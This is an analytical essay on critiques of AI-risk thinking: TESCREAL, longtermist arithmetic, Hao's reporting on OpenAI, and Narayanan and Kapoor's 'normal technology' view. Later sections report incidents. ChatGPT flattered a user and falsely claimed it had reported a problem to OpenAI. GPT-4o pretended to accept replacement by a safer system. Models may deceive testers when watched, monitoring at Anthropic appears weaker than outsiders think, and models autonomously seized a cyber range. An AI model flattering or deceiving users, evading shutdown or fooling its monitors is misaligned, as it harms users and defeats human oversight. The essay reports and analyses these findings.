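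Huxley's career also shows the limits of judging an idea by its origins. He was the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, yet few people would call wildlife conservation a form of eugenics. Modern transhumanists say they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, while 20th-century eugenicists often had the state choose for people. Torres replies that a "liberal" programme would probably restrict freedom in practice, since people might have little real choice about enhancement once others were enhanced.

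The authors' evidence about living people doesn't depend on Huxley. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article for Truthdig, Torres cites an old email in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologized in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Torres also quotes a paper in which Bostrom listed as a possible existential risk that less intellectual people would outbreed the rest. These are serious charges against Bostrom and anyone who agrees with him, but they are poor evidence about the motives of someone who donates to malaria charities or of an engineer at an AI company who has never read him.

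The third step is the promised utopia, which the authors compare to religious beliefs about the end of the world. In the version Torres describes, people use AGI to become immortal, upload their minds to computers and fill the universe with happy digital beings. An AGI that does what people want would create this paradise, and one that doesn't would kill everyone, so the hope and the fear are "two sides of the same coin".

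Gebru and Torres then argue that this quest produces unsafe systems now. Engineers test a product against its intended use, for example by checking that a bridge can carry a certain load. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that nobody can do this for AGI because its uses are undefined. They recommend building systems with specific purposes instead. This is probably their most useful argument, and it doesn't depend on what they say about Huxley. Many AI safety researchers share the worry but tend to look for better tests, which Gebru and Torres think helps advance the AGI project.

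The argument is weakest where it moves from the history of these ideologies to the claim that they drive the race. Torres grants in the Truthdig article that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the ideologies "no less integral" to the race. Showing this would require some reason to think that companies would have left such a valuable technology alone without utopian ideas. Ideology more plausibly explains why a few people started early, when there was little money to be made.

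### Bostrom's calculation and tiny probabilities

Torres's deepest objection is to the way longtermists reason about the future. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at any time. If each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ years} \times 10^9 \text{ people}}{10^2 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16}$$

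Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected benefit is

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

That is a hundred million lives. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life, saving that many with mosquito nets would cost $550 billion, even if there were that many people whom nets could save.

This is Bostrom's cautious version, without space travel or digital minds. Truthdig quotes another, in which he gives a one per cent chance to a future of 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives. He says that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives. His figures multiply out to 10<sup>30</sup>, ten billion times as many, though readers can easily miss the error with numbers this large.

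The result depends on several premises. One is that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers deny this, since a person who never exists does not miss anything. Another is that humanity will last the full billion years once it escapes the present danger. If there were instead a one per cent chance of extinction in every later century, humanity could expect to survive for only about a hundred more centuries. Changing either premise makes a very large difference:

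| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over the next billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100 million |
| Everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction each century | 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,000 |
| Only people alive today | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 80 |

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which actions lower the risk, and that people should multiply value by probability however small the probability. The last assumption leads to an absurdity that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You do not believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt.

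Brennan offers two replies to this. First, people who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and near, so they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. If AI had a ten per cent chance of killing everyone and a research programme could lower that by a hundredth of a percentage point, the programme would be expected to save 800,000 people now alive. This is a good reply about AI as a whole. A single donor's effect on the risk may still be minute, but people accept having such small effects elsewhere, such as when they vote in national elections.

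Second, Brennan says that longtermist philosophers regard Pascal's mugging as a paradox and are looking for a way out. The example given is "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values" by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. But they find no easy way out. They show that anyone who refuses to gamble everything on tiny chances must either be absurdly cautious in other cases or give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

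Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past some point because human reasoning is fallible. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop. This worries Torres, who asks "what exactly is off the table" for protecting a utopia of astronomical value. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population.

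Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was defending an international treaty backed by force, and that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Brennan also points out that the movement's large funders split their money between helping present and future people, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the most extreme arguments. That record is reassuring, though it reflects the good sense of the people involved more than any limit the theory places on such actions.

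### Shared history and shared belief

Brennan's main criticism of TESCREAL is that Torres treats people who share the assumptions behind a debate as if they held the same position in it. Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech, and a medieval peasant would find them much alike, but it would be a mistake to attribute one party's platform to the other. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will transform the future, but Yudkowsky wants to halt its development and Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders notice such shared assumptions.

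An effective altruist can also fear AI without accepting transhumanism or longtermism. The example of the programme that would save 800,000 living people shows that longtermism isn't necessary. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within decades will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres replies that the seven ideologies are distinct but very close together, like places on a wall map that seem to merge when seen from across the room. Not every effective altruist is a longtermist, and Torres would not count some effective altruists as TESCREALists. Torres reserves the term for people who believe that humanity ought to create a "posthuman" species, either by transforming people or by building machines to replace them.

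This test is stricter than the one in Torres's 2023 article, which counted anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A rationalist who bought mosquito nets on GiveWell's advice was a TESCREAList under the old definition but isn't under the new one, which meets much of Brennan's objection. But the new definition also makes the claim that TESCREALists share a vision of the future true by definition. It is unclear how many people in AI hold that vision. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a commenter on the post guesses that fewer than a fifth of tech employees are, but neither cites a survey.

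Torres's boldest claim is that doomers and accelerationists want almost the same thing. Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, who promotes rapid AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Both hope that superintelligent beings will spread through the universe. Verdon doesn't mind if these beings have values of their own and replace humanity. Yudkowsky wants them to share human values, but he has said that he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create "god-like things" that cared about each other and had fun.

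Torres has a good case about these two men's views of the distant future. But they would vote in opposite ways on any law to halt the building of superintelligence, and that difference matters to anyone deciding what to do about AI now. A person can also want to stop AI without sharing Yudkowsky's hopes. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

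## 2025 to 2026: AI labs as believers, and the dispute over existential risk

### Hao on belief inside OpenAI

Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, first appeared on Conover's show soon after the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Headgum's *What the Hell Happened at OpenAI with Karen Hao* described the future of AI as "at the mercy of the capitalist forces that drive it". She returned in May 2025 to discuss *Empire of AI*, her history of the company. That interview's title, "A.I. Companies Believe They're Making God", shifted the emphasis from money to faith.

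Hao made the same argument about faith in several other interviews about the book. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she called the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea" and a "quasi-religious notion" that work along one particular path will produce a kind of AI god. In a Democracy Now! interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she divided the believers into doomers and "boomers", her name for boosters. She said both groups think AGI is possible and coming soon, and therefore conclude that they need to control the technology themselves and "not democratize it".

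In *The Atlantic* in November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel described a leadership retreat at which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. The split between the factions also helps explain why Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after losing confidence in OpenAI's handling of safety. StationLM's *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale* reports that when Hao asked people in both factions about Altman, each side told her that he was one of them.

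For the book, Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of whom were current or former OpenAI staff. This makes it much better evidence about the labs than the family tree of ideas in the TESCREAL paper. But people can talk reverently about a forecast that also has some evidence behind it. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements of how a language model's prediction error, L, fell as they used more computing power, C, to train it:

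$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

By this formula, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes roughly a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much. The pattern was a scientific finding that other people could check, and it gave OpenAI a reason to spend enormous sums. But the formula doesn't show that a model with a low enough error would be an AGI, and believing that it would was closer to faith, at least in 2020.

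Hao's criticism of the industry doesn't depend on whether the believers are right. She told Democracy Now! that executives were already laying off workers because they thought AI could replace them, whether or not it could. She also compares the companies to colonial empires, and explained the comparison to Ed Zitron, another of Conover's guests, in Better Offline's *Empires of AI With Karen Hao*.

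### Belief and money

Hao's account of AI labs as believers is in tension with some of her other claims. In The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, she says that the leaders of AI companies "profit enormously off of this myth" and that she has internal documents showing they create it on purpose. She told The Intercept (2026) that the companies had used the story of AGI to gather "capital, land, energy, water, data". Someone who spreads a myth for profit need not believe it. She could answer that some people in the industry believe the myth and others sell it, and that Altman succeeded by persuading both groups.

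OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which suits either reading because it both makes a prophecy and describes a very large market. The journalist Brian Merchant, a guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, has written a report on AGI as central to the business model of OpenAI and similar companies. In late 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits.

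Private motives are harder to establish than funding. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked whether hopes of abundance drive the heads of the AI companies, Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, said he tries not to pretend he knows "what's going on inside people's heads".

| Year | Company | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | Grant from Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
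| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Investors led by Jaan Tallinn, including Dustin Moskovitz | $124 million |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Investors led by Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft | About $10 billion, as reported |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic | Amazon | $8 billion |

Open Philanthropy's grant bought its director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he hoped to influence the lab's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei, then at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

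Anthropic depended more on effective altruists early on. Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million of the $704 million raised in its first two rounds (71 per cent). Without these investors the company might not have got started, or would have started smaller. But Amazon alone then invested more than eleven times as much as both rounds together, seeking a supplier of AI and a customer for its data centres. Effective altruism is partly responsible for Anthropic's existence, but it doesn't explain why the company grew so large.

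The funding is also weak evidence of how many people in the labs hold the more exotic beliefs. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled someone at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. She didn't think this belief was common in the labs, though she thought it made work on safety policy harder. Her impression is anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that most AI researchers want machines to replace humanity.

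### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best test of what happens when belief and money conflict. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

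The evidence is mixed on whether doomers dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous technology, as many commentators assumed. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for the review, but Toner's account also reads mostly as a complaint about honesty.

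Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. At the time, many of them were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Boomers at OpenAI believed in building AGI quickly, and doing so under Altman would also make the shares more valuable, so their behaviour doesn't show which motive was stronger. The directors had the legal power to act against the company's commercial interests, but they could not enforce their decision. If ideology was a strong influence on OpenAI, it was not the doomers' ideology.

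### Narayanan and Kapoor against the forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the guests who challenged the prediction itself. When they first came on the show in October 2024, Narayanan was a professor of computer science at Princeton and Kapoor was his doctoral student. They had just published *AI Snake Oil*, a book that separates AI that works from AI that does not. Their strongest criticism is of software that is supposed to predict what will happen to individual people. In one of their examples, 160 teams of researchers competed to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries did barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Factually! attributed the hype to how companies market AI rather than to what it can do.

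That argument does not settle what better AI might do later. The pair returned in March 2026 for a 77-minute interview, Headgum's *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, billed as a "rational and evidence-based" view of whether AI will "obliterate all of humanity". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, gives the full argument.

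They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in charge of AI and that its effects will take decades. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense, so the word does not mean unimportant. An invention has to become a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for about forty years because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks are also slow to adopt AI because mistakes there can be serious and regulators are watching.

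Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can be very good at a task and have no control over anything, and people decide how much control to give it. They therefore put less weight than most safety researchers on giving an AI the right goals. They would rather limit what it can access, monitor what it does and keep ways to shut it off, as engineers already do with other unreliable machines.

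Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment shows the difference. In it, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that nobody would give a system that much power unless it had done well at smaller jobs, and a system that took instructions so literally would fail at those. The usual rejoinder is that a clever enough system would behave well during the smaller jobs because it knew people were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models can deceive their testers, but they regard this as an ongoing engineering problem rather than a reason to expect disaster. Much of the disagreement is about whether testers can keep detecting deception as AI systems become more capable.

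They also reject estimates of the probability of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Neither method works for AI, which leaves only personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median expert forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A government that based its policy on such figures would have to choose between estimates that differ almost eightfold. This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a confident claim that the risk is negligible.

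None of this argument depends on longtermism or on anyone's beliefs about utopia. An effective altruist could accept all of it and move her donations from AI safety to malaria nets. Equally, everything Hao reports about OpenAI could be true and the forecast of dangerous AI could still be correct. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that an AGI able to do everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. They mainly disagreed about whether and when AI would become that capable.

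Narayanan and Kapoor do share one concern with Hao. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands because such policies concentrate power and leave society with a single point of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by better defending computer systems that attackers might target.

### Adler and Mollick

Conover interviewed two people with different views in the last week of 2025. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, appeared on 24 December. Headgum's *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler* listed "the mental health risks, the societal risks, and the unknown risks" together and did not suggest, as some earlier episodes had, that worrying about one kind of risk means neglecting another.

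Adler's own work connects AI ethics and AI safety. In 2025 he analysed the conversations of a Canadian man whom ChatGPT had persuaded over three weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When the man grew suspicious, ChatGPT told him it had reported the problem to OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. Adler ran a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages from the conversations through tools that OpenAI had helped develop, and the tools classed more than 85 per cent as showing unwavering agreement with the user. An AI ethics researcher would call this a present harm to a vulnerable person, while a safety researcher would call it a failure of alignment.

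In another experiment that year, Adler told GPT-4o that it was running a safety system for divers or pilots and could either let a safer program replace it or only pretend to. It pretended as often as 72 per cent of the time in some versions of the scenario, but as little as 18 per cent in others. Because the result changed so much with the wording, it is weak evidence that the model had a stable wish to survive, and better evidence that its makers could not predict what it would do.

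Adler blames competition for much of the danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)*, he discusses gaps in the companies' tests and the need for international rules and audits before anyone trains a superintelligence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he discusses OpenAI's culture and its nonprofit control at length. His explanation is closer to the "capitalist forces" discussed in Hao's first interview than to the religion discussed in her second.

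A week later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, came on to challenge Conover's skepticism with a practical case for AI. In 2023 he and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work over 40 per cent higher in quality. On a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it, users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The experiment suggests that AI is useful for some work but that its output should be checked.

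Mollick is not an AI doomer. In WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), he complained that people talk too much about catastrophe and too little about making AI work for people. Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick* reports that he considers AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities overrated. He disagreed with Conover about whether AI is useful, which is a separate question from whether it might kill everyone.

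Earwolf concedes in its description of the interview that AI "won't just disappear" even if the bubble bursts, and that people will have to live alongside some version of it. In 2024, Factually! promoted its interview with Zitron by calling AI's products costly and unreliable and asking what would happen to an industry that had bet so much on them. The new position is only a modest retreat, because a technology can outlast a bubble, as the internet did, without doing what its promoters promised. The description mentions no concession from Conover about existential risk.

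### The evidence of late 2026

Two reports from late 2026 bear on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July.

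METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than outsiders would think.

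This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of current AI but raises a problem for what they expect in the future. They expect monitoring and similar controls to keep AI safe as it improves, but at one of the leading labs those controls were not the main reason the risk was low. They could fairly answer that they have always asked for better controls. METR's doubts also don't support the idea that misaligned AI is about to cause a catastrophe.

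The second report, on capability, is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not planted any way to break in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

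The conditions favoured the attackers. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test also measured only what the models can do when asked to attack, not whether they would choose to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses first, but the test could not check this because the network had no defenders.

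Even so, the result weakens one part of their case. Slow adoption protects hospitals and banks because they have rules and fear lawsuits, but criminals have neither restraint and can use a new model as soon as they get it. The gap between intelligence and power is also smaller in hacking than in most fields, since a system good enough at breaking into networks can gain access that nobody gave it. Hao's description of AGI as a matter of faith also fits this danger poorly, because a government laboratory can measure it.

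### The statement against Anthropic and the "cult" debate

Critics who see the labs and the safety movement as one camp have to explain a public dispute in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, organized a new statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

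Amodei had signed the 2023 statement. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, had given the center about $9 million in 2022 and 2023. A movement that existed to promote the labs would be unlikely to attack the one it had the closest ties to, just before that company sold shares to the public. Some caution is needed because the signatories included accelerationists, who presumably had their own reasons, but the center chose which company to accuse and what to accuse it of.

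The quarrel fits a history in which the two sides started together and then split. The host of Metacast's *The AI Doomers* says doomers and accelerationists "historically share a common origin", yet the episode features Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who both want to halt the race. Hao's claim that doomers want to control AGI themselves is true of Anthropic's founders but not of people like Soares, who thinks nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

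Hao is as suspicious of Anthropic as its critics in the safety movement are. She told Inskeep (2026) that when she heard one of the company's founders would attend the pope's announcement of a document on AI, she first assumed that Anthropic was trying to "capture this religious institution". She added that the document turned out to be deeply critical of companies like Anthropic.

The charge that AI safety is a kind of religion has kept spreading. In September 2026 *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, asked on its podcast *Freed Up* whether effective altruism is "really a doom cult", and the hosts spent the first half-hour on effective altruists "who think we are all doomed". Zitron's *Better Offline* ran an episode on the "AI safety cult" the same month. The *Reason* episode is better evidence that the idea has reached a new audience, because Zitron was already a critic of the industry.

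Zitron's guest was Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future. According to Computer Says Maybe, another podcast that interviewed him, Becker thinks data centres in space and a disembodied, immortal life are scientifically impossible. If he is right, the astronomical numbers of future people in some longtermist calculations are fantasy. But that would not rule out AI risks that don't depend on colonizing space, such as an AI taking over a company's network.
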